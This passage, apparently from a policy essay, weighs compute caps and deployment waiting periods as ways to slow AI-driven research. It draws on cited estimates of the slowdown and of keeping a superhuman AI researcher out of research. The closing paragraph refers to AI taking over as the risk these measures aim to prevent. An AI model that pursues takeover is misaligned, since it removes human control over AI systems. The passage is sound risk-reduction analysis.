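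The compute cap is the strongest measure in the table, since it cuts experiments, training runs and the number of AI researchers a company can run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% would leave about a quarter as much. If only the compute for experiments fell by that factor, Greenblatt's formula would make software progress about half as fast, and having fewer AI researchers would slow it further. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favours using both a cap and a waiting period, because the cap works at once and the waiting period has more lasting effects.

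None of these rules would return research to people alone. By METR's figures, if Anthropic stopped using AI in its research today, a year's progress at the present pace would take about 20 months. The delay could be much longer once a SAR existed. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, keeping it out of the research could lengthen the wait for AGI from under a year to as many as seven and a half years, or somewhat less if companies kept buying chips. The company with the most reason to keep a SAR out of its research would also gain the most from using it.

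Competition from other developers limits how much time any one company can gain by slowing down. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so their lead is rarely longer than the year that Larsen and Dean's cap would add. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably be too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to negotiate a more durable arrangement. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which probably requires an agreement with China.
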